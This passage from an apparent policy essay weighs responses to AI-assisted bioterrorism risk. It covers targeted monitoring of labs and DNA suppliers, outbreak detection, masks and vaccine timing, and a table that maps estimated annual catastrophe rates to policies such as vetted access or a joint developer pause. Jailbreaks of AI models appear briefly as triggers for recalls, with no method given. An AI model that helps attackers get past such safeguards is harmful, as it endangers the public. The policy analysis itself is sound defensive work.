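Bostrom recommends much narrower measures for the near term. Governments could track dangerous materials and equipment, monitor scientists in certain laboratories and check their backgrounds, tighten know-your-customer rules for suppliers, and protect whistleblowers better. They could also have a few closely watched companies make synthetic DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. These measures affect thousands of people rather than the billions the Panopticon would affect. Bostrom warns that they cover only particular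 dangers and may not work for long. But biology is the danger that matters most here, and a few years of protection would give people time to develop other defences.

### Limiting the damage

Resilience measures are meant to lower *D* by making the attacks that succeed less deadly. They work whichever model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used none, so gaps in coverage don't weaken them.

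The first task is to notice an outbreak early. If cases double every four days, a warning 12 days earlier means health officials start with one-eighth as many cases. The Atlantic Council's biodefence commission wants governments to invest in AI that detects unusual patterns in data on human, animal and plant disease. It also recommends faster diagnosis and better tools for tracing a pathogen to the laboratory it came from. The commission supports stronger safeguards on AI models but says that even these won't be enough.

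Protective equipment can slow the disease before doctors have a treatment. Suppose each infected person infects three others. Masks that cut transmission by 40% would reduce that number to 1.8, and cleaner indoor air that cut transmission by 45% would reduce it to 1.65. The epidemic would keep growing with either measure alone. Together they would reduce the number to just under one (3 × 0.6 × 0.55), and the epidemic would shrink. Masks work against many airborne diseases, so governments can stockpile them without knowing which one will come.

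Scientists usually have to identify a pathogen before they can develop a vaccine against it. The first Covid-19 vaccines took almost 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval. If an epidemic's deaths were spread evenly over two years, a vaccine that arrived after 11 months and protected everyone immediately could prevent at most 54% of them. One that arrived after 100 days could prevent up to 86%. The time needed to make and distribute doses would lower both figures, so factories and delivery plans matter as much as laboratory speed.

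Much of the benefit would come from preventing deaths in natural pandemics. Halving *D* would save about 7,000 lives a year in Righetti's scenario with the AI coach. If a natural pandemic that killed 2.5 million people came once every 50 years, halving its death toll would save another 25,000 lives a year on average. A government could therefore justify much of the spending even if it thought a deliberate attack very unlikely.

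These measures are expensive and slow to build, and the hardest parts of RAND's plan would take more than four years. They also do little against a poison that kills within hours or an attack on a power grid. They fit best when the main danger is a contagious disease and many attackers are beyond the reach of any company's safeguards.

### From an estimate to a decision

The choice among these policies depends on three estimates. The first is λ, which should count all AI-assisted catastrophes that get past existing enforcement, whichever model the attacker used. The second is whether developers and police usually act before an attacker has what the attack requires. The third is coverage, or whether most attackers have to use monitored models and suppliers that screen orders.

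The lowest boundary in the table, 0.0002, is the British limit of one in 5,000 a year for major industrial accidents. The boundaries at 0.01 and 1 are rougher judgements, and a government could reasonably move them. Some spending on resilience is worthwhile in every row.

| Estimated λ a year | Response | Coverage | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0002 | Fast or slow | Good or poor | General release with ordinary safeguards and monitoring |
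| 0.0002 to 0.01 | Fast | Good | Dangerous capabilities for vetted users only; repair narrow jailbreaks without a recall |
| 0.0002 to 0.01 | Slow | Good | Withhold dangerous capabilities; recall the model if a universal jailbreak gives attackers something new |
| 0.0002 to 0.01 | Fast or slow | Poor | Vetted access, with most new effort going into DNA screening and resilience |
| 0.01 to 1 | Fast or slow | Good | Delay new models and recall existing ones until better defences bring λ down |
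| 0.01 to 1 | Fast or slow | Poor | Joint pause by developers, mandatory screening of materials and emergency spending on resilience |
| Above 1 | Fast or slow | Good or poor | All of the above, plus targeted surveillance; consider wider surveillance only if this fails |

If enforcement removed 90% of the risk that the AI coach adds in Righetti's scenario, λ for that added risk would be about 0.00085. Open-weight models make coverage poor, so the fourth row applies. But at the top of his range, λ would be about 0.014, and the sixth row would apply. A government that took this uncertainty seriously would start on screening and resilience now and agree with developers in advance on what would trigger a joint pause.
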